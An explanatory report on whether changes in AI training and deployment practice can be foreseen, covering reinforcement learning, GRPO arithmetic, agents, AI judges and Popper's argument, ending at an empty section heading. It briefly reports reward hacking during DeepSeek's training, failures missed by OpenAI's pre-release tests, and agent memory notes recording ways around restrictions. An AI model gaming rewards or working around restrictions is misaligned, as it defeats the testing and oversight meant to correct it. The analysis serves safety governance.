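# Can changes in how AI is trained and deployed be foreseen as capabilities grow?

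## The claim and the terms it needs

Every few years, AI companies find new ways to train, test, release and run their models, and laws and safety plans written for the old methods then have to cover the new ones. In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for limiting catastrophic risks. When it released the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, were "essentially chat interfaces" in 2023. A person typed a question and the model replied in text. The models of 2026 browse the web, write and run code, operate computers and take many steps on their own.

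Anthropic (2023) expected to revise its policy, calling it a framework that "will evolve over time", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Could Anthropic have written a policy in 2023 that fitted the agents of 2026? One answer is no, because nobody can describe the methods of a few years ahead in enough detail, and soon enough, for a plan to take account of them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives a version of this view, saying that both the timing and the path of important breakthroughs are highly uncertain, so governments struggle to prepare and often end up reacting.

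### How developers train, test and release a model

Developers begin with *pretraining*, traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much use for answering questions.

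*Post-training* covers all the later training that shapes the base model's behaviour and skills. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples that developers have chosen. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, and the training software rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. People can judge the outputs by marking the answers they prefer. For mathematics and computer code, an automatic check can often judge whether an answer is correct. Developers call training against such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

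Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining because a model must sometimes succeed to learn from rewards. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. A model that started from random settings would almost never find every move, so it would have nothing to learn from. Language presents the same difficulty because the number of possible outputs is enormous, so developers always start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model.

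Developers then alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. They fit the model into a larger system with a chat window, content filters and perhaps access to tools. After releasing the system, they watch how it behaves in use and update it. These stages overlap in practice, but many safety rules depend on the usual order, in which a developer finishes training, tests the result and then releases what it has tested.

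*Inference* means running a trained model, and *inference compute* is the computation this takes. Until a few years ago, developers got most of their gains from larger training runs. More recently, they have also made gains by letting a model write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before its answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube". A reasoning model worked through the clues and considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering "coffee bean". Writing out the reasoning takes more computation each time someone uses the model this way.

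An *agent* is a model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task, with little human input between steps. *Scaffolding* is the software that connects the model to its tools, which may include a web browser, a computer desktop and some form of memory.

In this report, *development practice* means the methods developers use to train, test, release and run AI systems. It differs from capability, which is what a given model can do.

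### The argument in four steps

1. As models become more capable, training and deployment methods that used to fail begin to work, and become worth adopting.
2. Some of these methods differ in kind from the old ones.
3. Nobody can specify which methods developers will adopt, or in what form, early enough to plan for them.
4. Plans that presuppose today's practice will therefore fail in ways that their authors cannot list.

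Reasoning models show how rising capability can make a little-used method useful. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, point out that extra computation at inference did little for earlier models, which is part of why reasoning models arrived only in late 2024. Reinforcement learning made models better at using the extra computation, and developers across the industry adopted long chains of thought. Shen and colleagues found a similar effect in their chess models. For a model with 20 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the optimal share of computation for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew. A chess model of that size is far from a commercial product, but it shows how a method can become much more useful as scale increases.

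It is easy to grant that some past changes were changes of kind. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) counts at least four changes of dominant paradigm between 2018 and 2026. Developers at first adapted a pretrained model separately to each task. Later they put a few worked examples into the prompt of one large model, then trained models to follow instructions with the help of human judgements, and then moved to reasoning models and agents. (This makes four changes only if we count reasoning models and agents separately, and another historian might draw the lines elsewhere.) The history does not show that anyone was surprised, since it would include a change even if every specialist had seen it coming.

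The argument therefore depends mostly on the step about foresight, and two phrases in that step need care. Whether a change is foreseen "early enough to plan for" depends on how long the plan takes. A developer can rebuild a set of tests much faster than a parliament can amend a law, so the same change may give the developer adequate warning and the parliament none. "Nobody can" has a weak reading, that no one has yet managed to specify such changes reliably, and a strong reading, that no one could, however clever or well informed. Past forecasts are evidence about the weak reading, but the strong one requires an argument from the nature of invention. The weak reading alone gives a planner reason to worry if it stays true for the life of the plan.

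The conclusion concerns plans, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) calls the faulty habit "predict-then-act", in which planners settle on a forecast and build the policy on it. Under deep uncertainty, this leads either to gridlock, because the parties cannot agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence, and then to failure when events depart from the forecast. The four-step argument adds that planners cannot list the failures, so they cannot write a fallback for each one and have to depend on noticing trouble and reacting to it.

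Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, and that they ran into "novel failures" that its existing pre-release tests had not caught. Tests designed for models that work in short stretches may miss unwanted actions that a persistent model has time to take. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour. The episode fits the argument's conclusion quite well, but the account is the company's own. The company also caught the failures during limited internal use and repaired its tests, so a plan that fails in an unlisted way need not end in disaster.

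The more a plan assumes about current practice, the more the argument weakens it. The argument barely affects a law that makes a developer pay for the damage its systems cause, because such a law assumes very little about how the developer trained them.

### What counts as a qualitative change

"Differ in kind" is too vague to argue about without a test, so this report calls a change in practice *qualitative* if a plan, rule or measurement designed for the old practice no longer applies as written. The change need not be clever or large.

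In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". This means the developer stops to test at set points as the computation used in training grows. The policy also added a test every three months to detect improvements in such things as fine-tuning and tools. The test case here is the compute-based rule alone.

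Some notation from Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, makes it easier to see how much ground this rule covers. Qiu writes a model as a probability distribution

$$P_\theta(d \mid c)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $c$ for the context (everything in front of the model at that moment, from the user's prompt to documents it has retrieved) and $d$ for its decision, which may be a word, a chain of thought or an action. A developer who wants better decisions can spend money in three places. Training, with a budget of $B_\theta$, changes the parameters. Computation at the moment of decision, $B_d$, lets the model search among possible answers and check them. And $B_c$ pays for the machinery that gathers, selects and stores what goes into the context. To find out which budget produced a gain, Qiu would hold two of them fixed and vary the third. Qiu's is a position paper and reports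 no new experiment, but the bookkeeping is useful whether or not its larger thesis holds up. The rule about points on the curve follows $B_\theta$ and nothing else.

Making a pretraining run ten times larger is a large change but not a qualitative one, because the rule still applies exactly as written. Bengio and colleagues put the growth of training computation for the largest models at about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase amounts to about seventeen months of ordinary growth. The developer passes more points on the curve and tests at each of them. The resulting model may be able to do alarming things, which the tests are meant to detect. A *training compute threshold*, a legal trigger at a stated number of operations, also still applies as written, though the larger run may cross it.

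Now let the developer leave the trained model alone and have it reason for much longer before it answers. Only $B_d$ rises. No new point on the training curve comes up, so under the rule nobody has to test again, and yet the model can do more than it could. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique called recursive self-aggregation, which spends extra computation at inference and with which a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, performed on a par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A test result now means little unless it comes with a statement of how long the model had to think. A test by the calendar may pick up the gain when its date comes round, provided the testers let the model think for as long as its users will. One can also mend the rule itself. Goemans and colleagues describe developers who increasingly ask what capabilities somebody with given resources could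 draw out of a model in a given time. But that is a different rule, and the need for it makes this a qualitative change. (Real reasoning models muddy the example, since developers also give them additional reinforcement learning, which moves $B_\theta$ as well.)

The remaining case is an agent that keeps notes between sessions on what worked, what the user likes and what to try next. The developer tested $P_\theta(d \mid c)$ on contexts that its testers supplied. Three months later $\theta$ is the same, but $c$ includes notes that no tester has read. The model's decisions depend on $c$, so they can differ from those seen in testing, yet the rule does not require another test. The usual order of training, testing and release also holds less well, because the agent has changed somewhat since it was tested. Most of these changes will be harmless, such as a note that someone prefers European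 date formats, but the rule does not distinguish that note from one that records a way around a restriction. By the definition this is again a qualitative change, though how much it matters depends on how much the agent writes down and how heavily it relies on those notes. It is also a modest form of *continual learning*, which is learning that continues after release, through stored memory or changes to the parameters.

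These verdicts would be different for another rule. A rule that developers must protect their models' parameters from theft, for example, would still work after all three changes. Whether a change is qualitative therefore depends on the plan as well as the change. One objection to this test is that a badly drafted plan can make a trivial change look important. A rule that names one brand of chip fails when a developer switches supplier, even though the switch matters little to AI as a whole.

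A sensible way to judge a change is by how many plans it upsets, and how deeply. Long reasoning is disruptive by that measure. Goemans and colleagues observe that company safety frameworks, and much regulation in the European Union, New York and California, focus on the individual model before its release. This approach assumes that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the computation and data used to train it, and long reasoning weakens that assumption everywhere the approach is used. They still want to keep such rules and add others, because training still matters a great deal.

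### Five questions of foresight

Two people can argue for a long time over whether anyone foresaw reasoning models when one of them means the general idea and the other means the working method. The *five questions of foresight* are this reference's own working scale for keeping such things apart:

1. Did anyone foresee *that* practice would change?
2. Did they foresee to what *family* of methods?
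3. Did they foresee by which *recipe*?
4. Did they foresee *when*?
5. Did they foresee with what *consequences*?

A family is a broad approach, such as letting a model think for longer. A recipe is a procedure that a competent team could follow to make the approach work.

How well reasoning models were foreseen varies greatly across this scale. When Anthropic promised in 2023 to let its policy evolve, it took for granted that practice would change. This sort of foresight is easy, and almost everyone in the field had it. Researchers also knew of the family that reasoning models belong to, and had tried the general approach before it became important. Goemans and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2023 to support their point that earlier models gained little from extra inference.

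The training recipe is harder to foresee. The models in that early work had not been taught through reinforcement learning to make good use of extra computation, and their results were disappointing. A planner who read it could reasonably have concluded that long reasoning does not help much. Those results were a poor guide to how well long reasoning would work with such training, and to when that would happen.

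Anthropic foresaw some of the consequences in 2023. It added a test every three months to the one tied to training computation, presumably because it expected models to improve between larger training runs. That falls short of foreseeing how long reasoning would affect rules based on training computation. In June 2026, about a year and a half after the first reasoning models, Goemans and colleagues were still working out what the change meant for governance. One company's policy is weak evidence, though, and someone else may have predicted all of this in 2023.

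A planner who wants only to put a review date into a law needs to know only that practice will change, but one who has to choose what a legal threshold should measure needs to know roughly which recipe is coming and how it will affect the measurement. Conceding the first two questions weakens the four-step argument only slightly, because the argument is about the form and timing of changes, and about effects on plans that nobody has yet worked out.

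### Four other claims about unpredictability

If developers permanently froze their methods and only made the same kind of training run larger, there would be no further changes in practice to foresee. The claim would no longer apply, but four other familiar claims could all still be true.

People often say that specific capabilities appear unexpectedly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that engineers arguing that a bridge or an aircraft is safe begin with a specification, whereas AI developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it. CFG, a Brussels think tank, compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are, which leaves some capabilities for users to find after release. Evaluators would still be discovering capabilities if training and deployment methods stopped changing. They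 could also find every capability of today's model without knowing how its developer will train the next one.

People also often say that a model's behaviour is unpredictable. The essay *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* makes the stronger claim that the more intelligent an AI is, the harder its actions are to predict, until at some level prediction becomes impossible. That claim is about what a system will do, whereas development practice is about what developers will do, and one can be predictable when the other is not. Someone could know for certain that next year's leading product will be an agent with a permanent memory, and still have no idea what it will do when a customer gives it an odd request.

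Sudden jumps in capability are harder to separate from changes of method. In a standard example, Bengio and colleagues report that models suddenly became better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as developers made them bigger. They call this an "emergent capability", and add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. Because the leap came with a new way of using the model, the example is at least partly one of changed practice. If a jump came from scale alone, Anthropic's test at the next point on the curve might detect it, and the rule would apply as written.

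Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. They present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from a standstill to AI that matches people at most mental work. In the scenario of continued rapid progress, AI systems can by 2030 carry out many professional tasks that take a person a month, and can to some extent learn on the job. Developers get there either by extending existing approaches or by using new algorithms. The OECD specified the year and the level of capability but not the method. Someone who accepted the forecast, including its date, would still not know what a safety test for those systems should measure.

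## How greater capability makes new methods workable

In October 2018 Google released BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters that could not write a coherent paragraph. To use BERT to sort reviews or answer questions about a passage, people had to add a small task-specific part and train it on examples of that task. GPT-2, an early text-writing model from OpenAI, could attempt some tasks without this extra training, but Kaliaperumal notes that it was not good enough to compete. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could do many tasks when given a few worked examples in its prompt. It scored only 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which the specially trained model T5 had reached 90.3, but people could now get usable results on many tasks without training anything.

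Prompting fits the first step of the argument, that rising capability makes failing methods work. It did badly at first and became useful when models improved. The change was also qualitative, because a user could give GPT-3 a new task by typing a few lines. A company that tested every task-specific model before using it, which was a sensible rule in 2019, would then have no new model to test.

Kaliaperumal's history continues through training with human feedback in 2022 and 2023 to reasoning models and agents from 2024. We can't infer causes from the order of events, because investment might have driven both capability and methods. It helps to look at exactly how a better model makes a particular method usable.

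### Rewards need some successes

The success rate a model needs before it can learn from rewards is simplest to calculate for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common version of reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

In GRPO the model attempts the same task several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward. The software then has to work out whether a given reward is better or worse than expected. An earlier method trained an additional model, usually of similar size, to supply the expectation. GRPO uses the average of the group instead. If there are $G$ attempts and attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

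$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only one attempt is correct, it gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26, so the single success has a strong effect. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Because each attempt counts only in comparison with the others, developers often use far more attempts per task with GRPO than with older methods, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

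Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) instead calculates the average number of attempts a model needs to produce both a success and a failure, which is $1/(p(1-p))-1$. The table shows the results of both calculations for groups of 16, along with the number of useful tasks in a batch of 32, the batch size DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1.

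| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a mixed group of 16 | Useful tasks out of 32 | Average attempts until the results are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 4.8 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 26 | 10 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 32 | 3 |

When the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 32 tasks has only about a 40% chance of yielding any usable signal, and the developer still pays for all 512 attempts. When it succeeds once in ten, most of the batch is useful. The method is the same in both rows, but it becomes worth its cost because the model has improved.

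The signal fades again when the model becomes very good, since a success rate of 99% also gives a mixed group only 15% of the time. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the number of problems with a perfect score kept growing during training. Their software discarded groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong, and kept sampling until it had a full batch of mixed groups. Uninformative groups left in the batch shrink the overall training signal and make it noisier, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains.

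OpenAI released an early version of o1 on September 12, 2024. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. According to the company, o1 ranked among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying test for the mathematics olympiad. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* quotes OpenAI's finding that o1 improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI as saying that it used another ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on the later model o3.

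OpenAI did not publish its training method, so the best evidence comes from DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the usual stage of imitating human examples. They rewarded only correct answers and a required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. If it had begun with a 15.6% chance of solving each training problem, about 93% of its groups of answers would have included both right and wrong ones from the first step. This is only a rough sign that the model started in the workable range, because real problems vary in difficulty and the 15.6% comes from a test rather than the training problems.

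The same team had first tried the method on smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models didn't improve meaningfully on the AIME, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked when the team moved to models with 32 billion or more parameters. This comes close to an experimental test of the first step, since the same team tried the method on both weaker and stronger models.

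Size does not quite explain this, however. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The trained version scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. Plausibly, its earlier mathematical training already let it solve enough problems to learn from its successes. The team chose a model from August 2024, before o1 came out, so that it could not have learned its reasoning from o1's published answers.

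R1-Zero also meets the test for a qualitative change. It generated the examples from which it learned to reason, so a safety plan that relied on vetting such examples would have had very little to check. Its chains of thought sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which would hinder any plan that relied on people reading them. For the finished R1, the team added a reward for staying in one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

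### Long tasks need reliable steps

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right is not dependable over a long task. If it must get all $n$ steps right, and gets each one right independently with probability $q$, its chance of finishing is $q^n$. Over 100 steps, 99% reliability per step gives a 37% chance of success, and 99.9% gives 90%. Cutting the error rate tenfold in this way makes the task that an agent has an even chance of finishing about ten times longer, from about 69 steps to about 690.

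Reliability matters for training as well as for use. Suppose a developer uses GRPO to train an agent on 100-step tasks and rewards only complete success. If the agent is 95% reliable at each step, it finishes about 0.6% of the time, and only 9% of groups of 16 attempts contain both successes and failures, the mix GRPO needs in order to learn. At 99% reliability, more than 99.9% of groups do. So an improvement that would look modest on a test of single steps can turn this kind of training from mostly wasted effort into a method that works on nearly every task.

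Real tasks depart from the formula in several ways. A good agent corrects some of its mistakes. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten errors in time, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Errors also cluster in particular tasks. If an agent never fails on half of its tasks and is 98% reliable per step on the other half, its average reliability per step is still 99%, but it finishes about 57% of its 100-step tasks.

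On the other hand, a slip that looks harmless can make later steps harder than they were in testing. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) warns that when an agent operates a computer screen, a small error in reading the screen or locating a button can easily cascade into failure. A web page may also change its layout or add a pop-up, so reliability measured on one day may not hold on another. The formula helps explain why small gains in reliability matter so much, but it is a poor way to forecast how well a particular agent will do.

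Early developers of agents coped with unreliable models by writing a program around them. The program decided when to call the model, which tool to use and what to keep in memory. Sang and colleagues write this arrangement as

$$a=f(\pi_\theta)$$

where $a$ is the action taken, $\pi_\theta$ is the model's own policy (its probabilities of acting in one way or another) and $f$ is the handwritten program. In the newer arrangement the developer trains the model to plan and use tools itself, and the agent's policy is more or less $\pi_\theta$ alone.

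The change happened mostly in 2024 and 2025. Sang and colleagues trace trained planning to o1, and the integration of tool use with reasoning to o3. AI research assistants that search the web changed in the same way. Google's early version followed a handwritten sequence of searching and report-writing, whereas OpenAI fine-tuned o3 to direct the research itself.

A safeguard can easily depend on how an agent's program is structured. Suppose a company's program sends the agent's plan to a person for approval before any step begins. This works as long as planning is a separate stage with its own output. If the model revises its plan continually while it acts, the approval rule no longer applies as written, and the company needs to put the check somewhere else, perhaps in the software that controls access to tools.

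Making this training practical took better engineering as well as better models. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because checking each attempt took too long. *LoongSage* (2026) describes a system for training agents on long tasks. Each attempt needs an isolated environment in which the agent can safely run programs and change files. A few very long attempts can hold up all the others, so the system lets the model keep generating attempts during training, even though some then come from a slightly older version of the model. *LoongSage* reports a speed-up of up to 1.4 times over a system that alternates between generating attempts and training. One company may therefore be able to train a model as an agent while another with an equally capable model cannot, a possibility that the first step of the argument leaves out.

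### From human raters to AI judges

Before 2022, language models could write fluently without being good at following instructions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and then ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, a *reward model* learned to predict which they would prefer, and the language model learned to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

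Human comparisons of answers take time, and a sufficiently good language model can make them instead. The standard example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022. Besta and colleagues distinguish two versions of AI feedback. In the original, developers train a reward model on a language model's preferences or criticisms. In the more direct version, a language model scores each answer during reinforcement learning, so there is no separate reward model to train.

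DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful using preferences from its earlier model V3, which compared pairs of answers to the same question. The team ran each comparison four times and averaged the scores, randomly swapping the order of the answers because a judge may favour whichever comes first. They kept only pairs with a meaningful difference in score and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, which left them with 66,000 pairs.

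All of this depends on a capable judge. When the team measured R1's safety on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Llama 2, a judge with 13 billion parameters, gave unreliable verdicts, so they switched to the stronger GPT-4o. In a sample of verdicts on the team's own safety questions, GPT-4o agreed with human assessments more than 95% of the time. These judges were marking tests rather than supplying training rewards, but reliability matters in training too, because a model trained on unreliable verdicts will learn the judge's mistakes.

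Greater capability can also make a method less effective. The better a model becomes at earning rewards, the more likely it is to find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call *reward hacking*. DeepSeek observed that longer training against its preference-based rewards could lead to this, so it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement learning stage. For mathematics and code, it avoided learned reward models and relied on fixed rules, such as comparing an answer with the known solution. Developers still use both human raters and AI judges, but they have switched to simple checking programs where a correct answer is easy to recognise.

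A developer can try to protect a model's values by training the people who rate its answers, giving them careful instructions and auditing a sample of their decisions. Replacing those raters with an AI judge is a qualitative change for any plan of this kind. The audit then has to look for different faults, including a preference for the first or longest answer and blind spots that the judge may share with the model it is judging.

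### Models that help develop other models

Much of AI development is programming, so models that can program may take over some of the work. Kaliaperumal reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in public software projects, rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. These scores are weak evidence of how much work companies have handed over to models. Kaliaperumal cautions that when developers optimize for a benchmark, gains on it can overstate how much models improve in new settings.

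The evidence is firmer for particular tasks in producing training data. *DAPO*, a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua, describes how researchers selected and converted mathematics problems to build a training set of 17,000 whose answers a simple program could check. Many problems had answers in the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, which a program may fail to recognise when the model writes it another way. The researchers had a language model rewrite such questions so that the answer became the whole number $a+b+c$.

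DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate 800,000 samples generated with R1, a practice called *distillation*. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. When the team instead trained a model of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 47%. Imitating a capable model helped the smaller model much more than its own trial and error did. Distillation is an old method, but it could not produce good reasoning in smaller models until there was a model that reasoned well enough to imitate.

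This falls well short of AI systems running the development of their successors. According to the paper's list of contributions, named people proposed GRPO, refined it and oversaw the final training. The models produced and judged data within a process that people had designed. These accounts come from the developers themselves, and nobody outside has measured what share of the work the models did. Even so, plans based on the idea that people write or select a model's training data already fit this practice poorly.

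### The method also makes the model more capable

DeepSeek trained two systems from the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, which had ordinary post-training, scored 39.2% on the 2024 AIME, while R1-Zero, which had reinforcement learning, scored 77.9%. Because the two shared the same pretraining, the difference must come from the later training. Extra computation at inference is also a poor substitute for such training. When GPT-4o answered each problem 64 times and the most common answer counted, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. These results suggest that new methods produce capability, and that the first step of the argument may reverse cause and effect.

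The way to find out is to hold one of the two fixed and vary the other. In the chess experiments described earlier, Shen and colleagues kept the post-training recipe the same and changed the pretrained model. Over the range they studied, the share $R$ of puzzles that a model solved at the first attempt, after a computation of $C$ on reinforcement learning, roughly followed

$$R=R_{\text{ref}}+B\,(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}})$$

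Here $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a reference amount of computation $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $B$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in computation. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining had a higher $R_{\text{ref}}$, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99 in magnitude. Models that had seen more moves also tended to have a larger $B$, so they learned faster from the same rewards. Starting reinforcement learning from a weakly pretrained model gave limited gains. A similar pattern appeared in versions of a billion-parameter language model taken from 14 points in its pretraining on mathematical text.

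*DAPO* keeps the pretrained model fixed and changes the training recipe. With plain GRPO, Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same model, and the ByteDance and Tsinghua team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. They added improvements one at a time. Changes such as a gentler penalty for overlong answers and more room for unlikely words to become likely raised the score to 42%, and discarding the uninformative groups raised it to 50%. The new recipe therefore added 20 points with the same starting model.

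Both directions are real, then, and their relative importance depends on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or only makes it more reliable at producing answers it could already produce occasionally. Researchers often study this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A small experiment by Kaliaperumal shows that a model can produce many correct answers that it doesn't produce reliably. In it, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 58 of 100 school mathematics problems when it always chose the most likely next token. When it made four varied attempts at each problem, it solved 79 at least once.

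Shen and colleagues summarise a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models new skills. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mainly sharpens skills the base model already has, because base models match or beat their trained versions when $k$ is large. Yuan and colleagues argued that training combines old skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues found both, with sudden breakthroughs on some problems and failure on others. If training only sharpens existing skills, the pretrained model limits what the method can achieve, so the first step deserves more of the credit. If training teaches new skills, the method deserves more.

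Shen and colleagues used chess to study how reinforcement learning changes a model, because they could compare the probability of every legal move before and after training. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. This mixture helps explain why success at the first attempt rose while pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, stayed nearly flat for the larger models. Training does not seem to have sharpened the probabilities equally in every position, since a simple transformation that assumes equal sharpening fitted the new probabilities only moderately well.

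Some of what the chess models learned looks closer to finding rare successes than to inventing a new kind of play. A move with a probability of 3% appears at least once in 16 attempts about 39% of the time, and GRPO can reinforce it only when it appears. The models' search also became broader but not much deeper, and they still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves. Language may be different, because a model can combine skills in far more ways than a chess player can choose a move, and practice on problems it sometimes solves may help with problems it has never solved. The chess study cannot settle the question for large language models, but it makes it hard to maintain that training only reinforces what a model already tends to do.

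The first step reduces to a claim about cost. A model has to succeed at least occasionally before rewards can teach it much, and a more capable model brings more tasks within reach at a price a developer will pay. This still holds when capability and methods advance each other in a loop, with no point at which capability clearly comes first. DeepSeek, for example, noticed that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have improved its base model before any reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek then used R1's answers to train smaller models.

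There is also no fixed level of capability at which a method begins to work, because developers can choose easier tasks, show the model some examples first or have it make more attempts. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts will almost always contain only failures, which makes it useless for training. A developer with enough compute for groups of 1,000 will get both successes and failures in a group about 63% of the time.

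## The argument that inventions cannot be predicted

The strong version of the third step is that nobody, however clever or well informed, could specify future methods in time. A list of failed forecasts can't establish that, because the next forecaster might do better. But some philosophers have argued that the idea of predicting an invention makes no sense. They were writing about history and science in general, so their arguments need examining in those terms before anyone applies them to AI.

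### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, published *The Poverty of Historicism* as a book in 1957. By "historicism" he meant an approach to social science that tries to predict history by discovering its laws or trends. Karl Marx was a main target, since he held that feudalism must give way to capitalism and capitalism to socialism. Popper's preface gives his refutation in a few lines, which begin like this:

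1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of our scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.

He concluded that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicists are attempting something impossible.

The first premise is hard to deny. In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) gives antibiotics as an example of a discovery that changed history. He illustrates the inference with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus reasoned from the best knowledge of his day, but he could not know what people would later learn about farming and population control.

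Popper found the second premise convincing in itself: if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that he did have a proof, which he published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. It aims to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

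The argument is roughly that a machine cannot predict its own future results in time. Suppose a machine starts at noon to predict what it will have worked out by one o'clock. It has to describe its own starting state and then trace everything it will do in the next hour, including this calculation. The description alone takes time, so the machine gets its answer at one o'clock or later, when it is no longer a prediction. Popper extended the result to whole societies, arguing that people who exchange their findings amount to one large predictor.

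Someone outside the society would avoid this problem, but would need to know nearly everything its members know that might affect their discoveries. This obstacle is practical, but it may be just as hard to overcome.

Popper also limited his conclusion by allowing conditional predictions, which state that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. For example, we can calculate that if a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving each task, most groups of 16 attempts will give GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, something to learn from. This prediction does not establish when a model will be that good, or whether a developer will then choose GRPO.

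The words "by rational or scientific methods" limit the argument too. McDonough thinks the argument defeats Marx, who claimed to have a scientific theory, but not the historian Oswald Spengler, who claimed an intuitive grasp of how civilisations rise and decline. By the same reasoning, Popper does not rule out a researcher's hunch about the next training method. A company can act on a hunch much more easily than a legislator who has to justify a rule in public.

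### MacIntyre's wheel and Finocchiaro's missing evidence

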